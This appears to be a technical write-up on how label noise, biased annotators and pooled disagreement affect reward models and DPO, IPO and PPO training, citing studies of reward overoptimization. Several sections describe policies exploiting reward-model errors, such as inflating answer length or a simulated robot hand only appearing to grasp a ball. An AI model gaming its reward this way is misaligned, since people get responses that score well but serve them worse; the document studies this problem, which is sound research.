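Random labeling mistakes mostly make the learned preferences weaker than people's real ones, and more data can largely make up for them. Mistakes that consistently favor one side can reverse a preference, and more data only makes the wrong result look more certain. Disagreement between people causes other problems, some of which appear even when every label is sincere.

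### Random flips shrink the margins

Suppose a share p of careful people prefer response A to response B, and random errors flip a share ε of the labels. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, give the share of recorded labels that favour A:

(1 − ε) · p + ε · (1 − p)

If p is 90% and ε is 0.2, this comes to 0.72 + 0.02, or 74%. The Bradley–Terry margin is the log-odds of the preference, so it falls from 2.20 to 1.05.

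| True share preferring A | Share of labels for A at ε = 0.2 | True margin | Learned margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |
| 100% | 80% | Infinite | 1.39 |

The labels still favour the better response in every row, as they do for any noise rate ε below one half. Large margins shrink the most, and none can exceed log((1 − ε)/ε).

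With this uneven shrinkage, the Bradley–Terry model no longer fits exactly. Its margins add, so if A beats B by 2.20 and B beats C by 2.20, A should beat C by 4.40. With 20% flips, the first two margins become 1.05 each and the third becomes 1.34, well short of their sum of 2.10. The reward model can't match all three margins at once, so its fitted rewards only approximate them.

Smaller margins have the same effect on the policy as a larger β. With β at 1 and an evenly split reference model, the flips lower the best policy's probability of A from 90% to 74%. With β at 0.1, that probability is above 99.9% with or without the flips. A developer can therefore offset the shrinkage by lowering β, but this also strengthens the effect of every other error in the rewards.

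Flips also make labels less informative. At a flip rate of ε = 0.2, a 60:40 preference looks like 56:44, because flips multiply its distance from an even split by 1 − 2ε. The number of labels needed to detect the preference grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ε)², to 2.8 times as many at ε = 0.2 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4. The error bound that Chowdhury and colleagues prove for a corrected DPO loss implies the same growth in the number of labels needed, though their proof assumes a simple form of policy and a known noise rate.

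Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, distinguish random flips from uncertainty about close pairs. They model uncertainty by dividing every true margin by the same number, ω, so the Bradley–Terry model still fits. If ω is 2, for example, margins of 2.20 and 4.40 become 1.10 and 2.20.

For both kinds of noise, DPO and several related losses can provably keep errors on new pairs close to zero until the noise rate approaches 50%. This requires plenty of data and a model that represents prompts with opposite right answers in clearly different ways internally. When those representations are similar, the amount of data needed rises sharply. The proof covers one-token answers and a limited number of training steps, so it is only a rough guide to training on long responses.

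### With one label per pair, there is nothing to average

Learning a margin of 1.05 requires enough labels to show the 74% share, but most preference pairs have only one label. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows how this affects DPO.

If nine of ten labels favour A, the average loss is lowest at a margin of 2.20. If there is only one label and it favours A, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and reaches its minimum only when the policy gives B zero probability. Changing β doesn't prevent this, because the best margin is infinite at every value of β.

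A few extra labels help only when they disagree. If 80% of people prefer A to B, three labels will all agree 52% of the time. A single label can't show any disagreement, and it will favour B 20% of the time.

This argument treats each pair separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. If raters chose the short answer in 80 of 100 similar pairs and the long one in the other 20, a model that can't tell the pairs apart will learn a margin of 1.39, the log-odds of 80%. A large model that trains on them for several passes can memorise individual pairs and move each pair's margin towards the answer its rater chose.

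The reward model in PPO is trained with the same loss and has the same infinite target. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this target does less harm in PPO because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite and leaves it underfitted. The KL penalty can then still restrain the policy. DPO has no separate reward model and so lacks this protection, although stopping training early can partly replace it.

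Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), gives the policy a finite target. Let h be the DPO margin before multiplication by β, which is the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's. The IPO loss for a pair is

L = (h − 1/(2β))²

With β at 0.1, the target for h is 5. The pair from the DPO section, with log-ratios of +2 and −3, already has h = 5. Its IPO loss is zero and would rise if h increased, while its DPO loss is 0.47 and would keep falling.

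When a pair has several labels, IPO's loss is lowest at h = (2p − 1)/(2β), where p is the share of labels favouring the first response. With β = 0.1, a 90% share gives a target of 4. Flipping each label with probability 0.2 lowers the expected share to 74% and the target to 2.4. In general, random flips at rate ε multiply every IPO target by 1 − 2ε.

DPO and IPO differ because the rewards behind DPO correspond to the log-odds of winning, while IPO uses the probability of winning. In log-odds, an improvement from 98% to 99% counts as much as one from 50% to 67%. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so under IPO the KL penalty always has some effect. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives an exact solution in which IPO can't change the odds between two responses by a factor of more than e^(1/β), or about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

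IPO's finite target can leave a pair of responses in the wrong order when the reference model is badly wrong. Chen and colleagues point out that IPO adds a fixed amount to the reference model's log-odds. At β = 0.1, if the reference model makes the rejected response more than 148 times as probable as the chosen one, a policy with zero IPO loss still makes the rejected response more probable.

### Flipped labels gain weight during training

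DPO and the reward-model loss both weight pairs by 1 − σ(m), so as the model learns, they put less weight on correctly labeled pairs and more on flipped ones.

Suppose 20% of labels are flipped and the model favors the better response by the same margin in every pair. The flipped labels' share of the total weight then grows as follows.

| Margin for the better response | Weight of a correct label | Weight of a flipped label | Flipped labels' share of total weight |
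|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 29% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 40% |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 50% |

At a margin of 1.39, the updates from correct and flipped labels cancel out, so the margin stops growing. This is the correct margin for labels that are right 80% of the time, so the weighting isn't a flaw in itself. It becomes a problem when the model can tell pairs apart, because the model then fits the correct labels, their weight drops towards zero, and the remaining updates come mostly from flipped labels.

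*Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) warns that a DPO model that has overfitted wrong labels can also make large updates on ambiguous pairs. According to *ROPO* (2024), a partly trained DPO model becomes worse at separating flipped pairs from correct ones as the noise rate rises and as true preferences approach 50:50. This is a problem for any method that identifies bad labels by their high loss.

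IPO doesn't remove the effect. Once a pair's margin reaches its target, a correct label produces no gradient, while a flipped label produces a gradient twice as large as it did at the start of training.

### PPO finds responses that the reward model overrates

A reward model with small errors can still be a poor target for optimisation. Suppose it scores 1,000 equally good responses with random errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the policy generates four of these responses, the one with the highest score is overrated by about 0.5 on average. The highest-scoring of all 1,000 is overrated by about 1.6. PPO similarly searches for high scores, so the errors that matter most are on the responses it finds, which may not be in the labelled data.

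Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by replacing human annotators with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised for the smaller models' scores with PPO or best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

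The true score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the true score:

Best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

PPO: R = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a describes the early gain, and b describes how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, best-of-n reaches its highest true score, 1.25, at a KL of 6.25. By a KL of 25, the gain is gone. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000.

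These labels contained no mistakes, because the large model always marked the response it scored higher as better. A limited dataset and a small reward model were still enough to cause over-optimisation, so removing every flipped label from a human dataset would not prevent it.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Training for one pass over four times as much data improved the true score substantially, but training for four passes over the same data didn't change it. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

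In experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, a KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve of true score against KL, without raising the true score at a given KL. Choosing the penalty coefficient β was therefore much like choosing when to stop training. They caution that this result may be sensitive to other PPO settings.

Errors that act like random noise differ from failures outside the training data. If the noise is independent of true quality and both follow normal distributions, part of every apparent gain is real on average. For example, if true quality has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.25, responses that score 2 points above average are on average 1.6 points above average in true quality. Optimisation then still improves the responses, but by less than the scores indicate.

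Training can make responses worse when the reward model misjudges responses unlike those in its training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. The researchers think such errors explain most of the fall in the true score.

Collecting fresh labels on the policy's latest responses and retraining the reward model addresses the second problem, because the training data then includes those responses. In their formula, retraining doesn't recover the gains lost to random noise. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation but brings smaller improvements each time.

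Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how far developers can safely optimise with a given amount of data. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and fitted smaller ones to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL. Ignoring constants, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the gain by only 22% and justifies about 50% more KL. Allowing more KL than the data supports risks over-optimisation.

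The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak scores when the labels had no noise. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well as the square root of log M, so the slow growth is better established than its exact shape.

The pattern also held when 33.6% of the labels differed from the judge's own ranking. Aouad and colleagues drew these noisy labels from Bradley–Terry probabilities, so the reversals fell mainly on pairs with similar scores. The result therefore doesn't show that training can tolerate a third of the labels being careless. They have not yet tested the law with human labels or by training a policy.

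DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, a loss that is zero once the margin reaches 1. They varied β and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with the dataset's. For all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. With the loosest KL limits, models performed best after training on only 25% of the data.

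IPO over-optimised less than the other two, and its 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no decline. This result supports using a finite target on real text. The 1-billion-parameter models did worst, reaching higher KL and declining almost immediately. A penalty on length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not prevent over-optimisation, so the models were probably exploiting other features as well as length.

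### A narrow majority can lose to the reference model

Suppose 60% of people prefer the short necklace answer and 40% the long one, and training has enough labels to learn this split. The best policy multiplies the reference model's odds by

(p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

With β at 0.5, this is 1.5², or 2.25. If the reference model is three times as likely to produce the long answer as the short one, the final odds for the short answer are 2.25 / 3, or 0.75. The policy gives the short answer a probability of 43%, although most people prefer it and its implicit reward is higher.

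Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, prove the general result for DPO and present it as an advantage of their own method, which learns from good-or-bad labels. But the exact optimum of the PPO objective follows the same formula, so switching from DPO to PPO doesn't avoid the problem. The outcome depends on β:

| β | Factor from the 60:40 labels | Probability of the majority's answer |
|---|---|---|
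| 1 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 43% |
| 0.37 | 3.0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 95% |

The formula also applies to kinds of answers. If all short answers have one reward and all long answers another, the labels change the odds between the two kinds by the same factor. A chat model could realistically start out writing three long answers for every short one.

If the minority's labels are sincere, a probability of 43% may serve people better than 95%, because 95% almost removes the answer that four in ten of them want.

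When each pair has only one label, that label may not match the majority's view. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Preferences Diverge*, showed 25 people two AI-generated images of "a human girl who used to be a cat". Eighteen preferred the image on the left, but the dataset labelled the one on the right as the winner. Training on that pair would push an image model towards the image that the other seven people chose.

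Zhang, Liu and colleagues distinguish labels that reflect genuine taste from those that come from laziness or misunderstanding. But they simulate both kinds by flipping labels at random, and their method gives both less weight. Reducing the weight of both makes sense for a model meant to follow the majority, but it would be a poor choice for one meant to serve different tastes.

### Pooling people with different values

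*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, instructions or mood. The paper proves that a Bradley–Terry model trained on data with hidden context ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair and a reward model flexible enough to learn any scores.

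Fitting a single reward model to annotators who disagree can produce a ranking that none of them holds. Suppose a prompt has a short, a medium and a long answer. Sixty percent of annotators want brevity and rank the answers short, medium, long. The other 40% want some detail but dislike padding, so they rank them medium, long, short. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to their comparisons gives rewards of about 0.31 for the medium answer, 0 for the short one and −1.24 for the long one.

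| Comparison | Share who prefer the first | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Short against medium | 60% | 42% |
| Short against long | 60% | 78% |
| Medium against long | 100% | 82% |

The model ranks the answers medium, short, long, which matches neither group's ranking. It puts the medium answer above the short one, although 60% of people prefer the short one. The medium answer comes first because nobody ranks it last. This result depends on which responses the developers happened to sample. Without the long answer in the data, the short answer would come first. Some people might still call the medium answer a fair compromise.

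Borda count also rewards dishonest voting. If the first group falsely claimed to prefer the long answer to the medium one, the short answer would come first. Annotators who understood this could influence the model by misreporting their preferences.

Comparisons also don't record how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot that can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of its users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility each because the information slightly annoys them, while the other 20% gain 20 units each. Mentioning the grant then has an average benefit of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1, or 3.2 units. But 80% of labels favour leaving it out, so the reward model learns to score the response without it 1.39 higher.

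If the information were worth only 2 units to low-income students, the average benefit would be −0.4 units, but the labels would be the same. More comparisons can't show which case is true, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for any method that uses only comparisons. They also show that the learned ranking still matches the ranking by average benefit when individual differences behave like noise that affects every response in the same way.

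Ratings can recover the average benefit if people report their values on an open scale, but a scale from 1 to 5 limits how large a difference they can report. If 80% of students are high-income and rate the response with grant information 3 and the one without it 4, while the low-income 20% rate them 5 and 1, both responses average 3.4, and the averages don't reflect the large benefit to the minority.

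Pooling can also mix different criteria. In HH-RLHF, annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and developers often train one reward model on both. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each test paired a harmful answer with a safe one.

| Training data | Scored the harmful answer higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
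|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness pairs | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness pairs | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model handled jailbreaks far worse than the harmlessness model and judged helpfulness slightly worse than the helpfulness model. The test covered only reward models, so it doesn't show how often a policy trained against them would give harmful answers.

### Bias in one direction survives more data

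The same noise rate can be fairly harmless or reverse a preference. Suppose the shorter response is better in half of all pairs and the longer one is better in the rest. Hurried annotators tend to pick whichever response looks more thorough. They mislabel 60% of the pairs where the shorter response is better and none of the others, so the overall noise rate is 30%.

If the 30% were random flips, most labels would favour the better response on every pair. Here, most labels favour the worse response on half of the pairs. For one of those pairs, the share favouring the worse response would probably fall between 50% and 70% with 100 labels and between 59% and 61% with 10,000, so the extra data makes the wrong answer look more certain. Phrasing can have a similar effect, as Ghafouri and colleagues found with their two versions of the reactor prompt.

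Optimisation can amplify a bias in the labels. If annotators favoured responses that were 50 words longer, a policy may learn to add 500. Gao, Schulman and Hilton mention seeing optimised policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that length explained more of the implicit reward in smaller models and under tighter KL limits (a larger β), and they suggest that models with limited capacity rely more on simple features. Length bias can therefore be a problem at a large β as well as a small one.

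Retraining on fresh labels doesn't help if the annotators share the bias. In an experiment by Christiano and colleagues, a simulated robot hand learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. More comparisons from people watching the same video would have rewarded the same behaviour. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's measurements exclude this kind of error because the model that labelled their data also served as the ground truth.

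A preference for long answers counts as a bias only if people change their minds after reading both responses carefully.

### Matching symptoms to causes

A falling win rate could come from any of these problems. The table lists more specific signs and a test for each cause.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Margins stay small even on easy pairs, but the order is usually right | Random flips | Check labels on pairs with known answers |
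| Margins keep growing on training pairs but not on new ones | Overfitting to single labels | Collect several labels per pair for a sample and compare the shares with the model's predictions |
| Reward and KL rise while people like the responses less | Over-optimisation | Have people compare saved copies of the policy |
| The reward favours one kind of answer, but the policy mostly writes another | The reference model outweighs a narrow majority | Train again with a smaller β |
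| The reward model contradicts clear majorities on some pairs | Pooling of different groups or criteria | Fit a reward model to each group or criterion |
| Adding labels makes the model more confident in a preference that experts reject | Directional bias | Compare labels on pairs that differ only in the suspected feature, such as length |

Over-optimisation and overfitting to wrong labels are easy to confuse in DPO, because in both cases the win rate can fall while the training loss improves. One way to tell them apart is to correct the labels on the same pairs and retrain with the same settings. If the win rate still peaks early and then falls, wrong labels were not the main cause.

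Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a test for detecting pooled labels from different groups, even when nobody recorded the groups. Their reward model learns a mean and a variance for each response, which gives an estimate of how much of the variation in people's judgements the text explains. The estimate was 0.89 for helpfulness pairs, 0.77 for harmlessness pairs and 0.53 for the two combined. A low value suggests that something missing from the data affects the labels, but it doesn't identify what, and careless labelling could lower it too.

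## How much label noise costs, and whether PPO or DPO suffers more

Randomly flipped labels do little harm while the noise rate is low, but a lot as it approaches 50%, where the labels carry no information. Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of this for language models. They found that adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when the noise rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Whether PPO or DPO is more robust to label noise is still an open question, because most experiments test only one of them.

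### What flips cost DPO

To control the error rate, Gao and colleagues treated a reward model's preferences as the correct labels. They trained this gold model, which had 11 billion parameters, on human comparisons for each of two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful answers in dialogue. The policy, a T5 model with 770 million parameters, wrote eight responses to each prompt, which the researchers grouped into four pairs. They used the gold model to pick the winner of each pair, then introduced errors in one of three ways.

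| Kind of noise | How a label goes wrong | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Every label has the same chance of flipping | Careless mistakes |
| Stochastic | The chance of a flip falls as the gap between the gold rewards grows | People's uncertainty about close pairs |
| Gaussian | Each gold reward gets a random error before the comparison | Labels from an imperfect reward model |

They trained the policy with DPO at noise rates up to 50%, with five to ten runs per setting. The gold model also judged the trained policy's responses against the SFT model's.

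Training still helped at 45% noise, where the policy won more than half of the comparisons on both tasks. At 50%, the policy did slightly worse than the model it started from. The three kinds of noise did about equal damage at the same noise rate.

The 30-point drop that Gao and colleagues report for ten more points of noise is the top of the range for data in which more than 40% of the labels are already wrong. Their abstract omits this condition, and the figure has spread without it. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a 10% increase in flips causing a 30% decrease in performance. A team that cuts its noise rate from 25% to 15% should expect to gain less than 10 points. In *ROPO*, DPO's win rate fell by 14.4% with 20% noisy labels, which is roughly in line with this.

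The steepening follows from the number of labels needed to detect a preference despite the noise. By the formula in the previous section, raising the noise from 10% to 20% multiplies that number by 1.8, while raising it from 40% to 45% multiplies it by 4.

Gao and colleagues also tried a larger β and more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), two standard ways to stop a model from fitting its data too closely. Neither reduced the damage from label noise. More dropout made the policy clearly worse, and a larger β sometimes did too.

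### Filtering with a judge that knows the answers

Removing doubtful pairs worked better. Gao and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry formula to calculate a confidence for each pair from its gold rewards, and dropped pairs whose confidence was below a threshold. A threshold of 0.8, which keeps only pairs whose gold rewards differ by at least 1.4, removed more than half of the data but still improved the policy at every noise rate for stochastic and Gaussian noise. A threshold of 0.99 left too little data and made the policy worse.

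Filtering out close pairs did not help with random noise, because random flips are just as common among clear pairs. Stochastic flips, by contrast, are concentrated among close pairs. At 20% noise on the summarising task, a pair with a gap of 0.2 had a 44% chance of being flipped, compared with 3% for a pair with a gap of 3.

The result shows that removing close pairs can help more than the lost data hurts, but it doesn't show that a real team could find those pairs. The confidence came from the gold model, which also defined the right answers, and a team with such a model could relabel every pair instead.

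In practice, the confidence would have to come from a reward model trained on the noisy labels. With 30% random flips, at most 70% of the labels can favour any response, so a perfectly fitted reward model would never reach a confidence of 0.8, and the filter would remove everything. Choosing what share of pairs to keep therefore makes more sense than copying a threshold.

### Reward models keep the order but lose confidence

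Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, found more reassuring results for reward models. They randomly flipped labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models of three sizes. They report that accuracy hardly changed until 30% to 40% of labels were wrong. The table shows how much of its best accuracy each reward model kept with 30% of labels flipped.

| Dataset | OPT-350M | TinyLlama-1B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
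|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |

"Hardly changed" describes the results on UltraFeedback and LMSYS better than those on the other two datasets. The percentages also understate the losses, because guessing already gets half of all pairs right. If a reward model's best accuracy were 70%, keeping 95% of it would leave 66.5%, a modest loss, but keeping 78.9% would leave about 55%, only about five points better than guessing.

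The flips changed the models' confidence much more clearly. As the noise rate rose, the predicted probability that the chosen response would win moved towards 50% for every dataset and model size. On UltraFeedback, the calibration error, which is the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual results, fell from 0.183 with no added flips to 0.086 with 30%. This improvement came from the flips making an overconfident reward model less confident, without teaching it anything about the responses.

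These results are compatible with the losses that Gao and colleagues measured. Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher reward, while the policy also depends on how much higher it is. Suppose 90% of careful people prefer response A to response B, the reference model is evenly split, and β is 0.5, the value Gao and colleagues used. With unlimited labels, random flips would have these effects:

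| Noise rate | Share of labels for A | Is A still ranked first? | Best policy's probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | Yes | 99% |
| 10% | 82% | Yes | 95% |
| 20% | 74% | Yes | 89% |
| 30% | 66% | Yes | 79% |
| 40% | 58% | Yes | 66% |
| 50% | 50% | No | 50% |

The reward model's accuracy on this pair stays perfect until the labels are pure noise, but the policy gets worse with each step up in noise, and by more each time. With limited labels, some pairs also end up in the wrong order, which makes the decline even steeper as noise nears 50%.

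Reward-model accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much label noise has harmed the policy. A team can measure this more directly by training one policy on the original labels and another on a cleaned sample of the same size, then comparing their outputs.

### The data matters as much as the noise rate

Im and Li studied why some datasets tolerate more flipped labels than others. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO, IPO and SLiC on short statements that a model should either endorse or reject, grouped by the trait they reveal. The model's internal representations of the statements to endorse and those to reject were far apart for one trait, a willingness to make a certain kind of trade, but close together for another, a desire to remove safety precautions.

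When the groups were well separated, accuracy on new statements stayed high over a wide range of noise rates and then fell quickly towards 50%. When they were poorly separated, accuracy began to fall at low noise rates and declined almost linearly. All three losses showed this pattern.

Separation depends on the model as well as the data. For the safety trait, the distance between the average representations of the two groups was 3.3 in Llama-3.2-3B, 5.1 in Llama-3.1-8B and 7.2 in the instruction-tuned version of the 8B model. Models with greater separation tolerated more flipped labels, although the benefit was small beyond a certain point. Im and Li suggest measuring this distance before training to decide whether a dataset needs a noise-resistant method. The distance is easy to measure, but they validated it on one-word judgements, and nobody knows how well it predicts the quality of long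 answers.

They chose these statements partly because HH-RLHF, the usual test data, already contains an estimated 25% to 30% of wrong labels. This affects how to read any experiment that adds flips to real data. If 25% of labels are wrong and a researcher flips 30% at random, some of the flips correct existing mistakes, and the total comes to

0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.40

An experiment described as having "30% noise" on HH-RLHF may therefore have 40%, and losses grow quickly at that level. This might help explain why the largest drop in Shen and colleagues' table was for a reward model trained on HH-RLHF, although the other three reward models trained on it had much smaller drops.

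Aouad and colleagues found that learning can continue even when 33.6% of 300,000 labels are wrong. Their scaling formula explained 95% to 96% of the variation for the two reward models they tested with noise, and about 99% for the same models without it.

Those percentages describe the shape of the curve, not its height. Aouad and colleagues fitted the formula separately to the noisy and clean results, so it could match both equally well even if noise had halved the gains. In their theory, noise doesn't change the growth rate but can lower the reward reached with a given number of comparisons. They suspect that more comparisons are needed before the noise averages out. The result supports continuing to collect imperfect labels, but it doesn't measure how much the noise reduces the gains.

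### When errors depend on the content

In all the experiments so far, every pair's label is more likely to be right than wrong, so more labels would eventually reveal the better response. Xu, Ye and colleagues tested a harsher case. They calculated each pair's flip probability from features such as response length, then flipped the label whenever that probability was above a threshold. Similar pairs therefore tended to be mislabeled together.

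The table shows their results for DPO with Pythia-1B, a small open model. HH Golden is a version of HH-RLHF in which the chosen and rejected responses come from clearly different sources. Accuracy is the share of clean test pairs on which the implicit reward is higher for the right response. The win rate is against the SFT model, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

| Flipped labels | UltraFeedback accuracy | UltraFeedback win rate | HH Golden accuracy | HH Golden win rate |
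|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 67.0% | 98.9% | 87.0% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 60.1% | 93.5% | 34.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 56.4% | 83.5% | 30.0% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 64.7% | 73.3% | 21.1% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 64.4% | 58.6% | 26.9% |

On HH Golden, flipping 10% of the labels lowered the win rate by 53 points, far more than Gao and colleagues found for any ten-point increase in noise. The policy still ranked 93.5% of test pairs correctly, yet it wrote worse answers than the model it started from. On UltraFeedback, the win rate with 40% of the labels flipped was close to the win rate with none flipped, although accuracy had fallen almost to chance. A team that looked only at accuracy would have misjudged both cases.

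Xu, Ye and colleagues report no matching run with random flips, so the collapse may be partly due to the unusual dataset rather than to errors that depend on content. The rise in the UltraFeedback win rate between 20% and 30% flips also suggests that results vary a good deal between training runs. Their larger models gave less erratic results. As flips on UltraFeedback increased from 20% to 40%, DPO's win rate fell from 62.9% to 56.1% with Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.8% to 35.4% with Mistral-7B. The Mistral policy was already worse than its SFT model at 20%, whereas Gao and colleagues' policies still gained at 45%, so Gao and colleagues' finding that training helps despite heavy noise does not always hold.

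### Does PPO or DPO suffer more?

Either method could plausibly handle label noise better. The argument for PPO is that developers usually train its reward model for a single pass, so the model has little chance to memorise individual labels. Correct labels on similar pairs can offset a flipped one, which affects the policy only through the reward model's scores. PPO also scores responses that the policy has just written. DPO trains the policy directly on the labels, so a flipped label pushes it towards a particular bad response, often over several passes.

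DPO might suffer less than PPO because it doesn't search for responses that a reward model overrates due to noisy labels. This protection is only partial, since DPO policies also over-optimise.

The usual settings could also affect which method suffers more. Random label flips shrink the reward margins, which keeps a DPO policy closer to the reference model at a fixed β. Many PPO implementations rescale rewards to a standard deviation of one, which largely undoes the shrinkage but also enlarges the reward model's random errors. A PPO run on noisy labels may therefore move further from the reference model than its reward model's confidence justifies.

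Theory doesn't settle whether label noise hurts PPO or DPO more. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* that when data and optimisation are otherwise perfect, randomly flipped labels distort the reward model's margin and DPO's implicit margin in the same way, leaving the two equal. Under simplifying linear assumptions, Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025) reduce both methods to the same statistical problem, estimating the parameters of a logistic regression, in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*. Any real difference must therefore come from limited data, limited models or the way training runs in practice, and only experiments can measure it.

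Very few experiments train both PPO and DPO on the same corrupted labels. Gao and colleagues used only DPO. They expect their results to carry over to PPO because the two share an objective, but they did not test this. Im and Li tested DPO and its relatives and left online reinforcement learning to future work. Shen and colleagues studied only the reward model. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), Xu, Ye and colleagues present their method as suitable for RLHF in general, but the appendix to the extended version lists training settings only for SFT and DPO.

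Chowdhury and colleagues trained models with both PPO and DPO in a test of their corrected loss. The task was to continue the first 20 tokens of a film review in a positive tone. They used GPT-2 Large as the policy and an existing sentiment classifier as the true reward, and flipped each of 10,000 training labels with a probability of 40%.

| Method | Average reward, clean labels | Average reward, 40% flips |
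|---|---|---|
| DPO after 400 steps | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| DPO after 1,000 steps | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| DPO with label smoothing | not tested | 0.83 |
| PPO with label smoothing | not tested | 0.87 |

At the end of training, DPO had lost 0.11 and PPO 0.21. The reported spread of the scores suggests that almost every review scored close to 0 or 1, so roughly 12% of the DPO policy's reviews and 22% of the PPO policy's were negative.

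DPO's apparent win here is fragile. After 400 steps, DPO was behind PPO's final score. Label smoothing, a change to the loss that the next section explains, also reversed the order. The reward model trained for 1,000 steps of 16 pairs, or 1.6 passes over the data, so it had some chance to memorise flipped labels. Chowdhury and colleagues were comparing loss functions within each method rather than PPO with DPO, and there is no sign that they tuned the two equally well. The task's reward is also unusually simple, and the policy is small by current standards.

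Even closely related losses rank differently from study to study. In *ROPO*, IPO lost much less than DPO, dropping 5.0% at 20% noise, but in Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment it finished at 0.82, below DPO's 0.88.

The evidence slightly favors DPO when labels are flipped at random on an easy task, but it is too thin to make label noise a good reason to choose either method yet. Computing cost, the availability of fresh responses and the team's ability to tune PPO are better-supported reasons.

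A fair test would start both methods from the same model, train them on the same corrupted labels and tune each separately at every noise rate, with several runs per setting. It would also help to include a version of DPO that trains on fresh responses labelled by the noisy reward model. If that version did as well as PPO, the benefit would come from the reward model and the fresh responses. If it did better, PPO's optimiser would probably be causing the extra damage.

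### Why flips may misjudge real disagreement

Researchers often use random flips to represent more than careless mistakes. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) flips a fixed share of pairs at random to stand for annotations that are "noisy, subjective, or contradictory". This method lets researchers set the noise rate exactly and keep clean labels for the test, but it treats disagreement between people as independent random errors.

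Flipping labels at random can make label noise look more harmful than it is. Random flips reverse clear cases as often as close ones, so the training data will contain pairs in which a correct, complete answer is ranked below nonsense, a choice few annotators would sincerely make. When people disagree because two responses are about equally good, learning the wrong order does little harm.

They can also understate it, because random flips on different pairs tend to cancel out, while a taste that many annotators share, such as a preference for longer answers, pushes their labels in the same direction. The results on HH Golden suggest that related errors may do far more damage than the noise rate implies.

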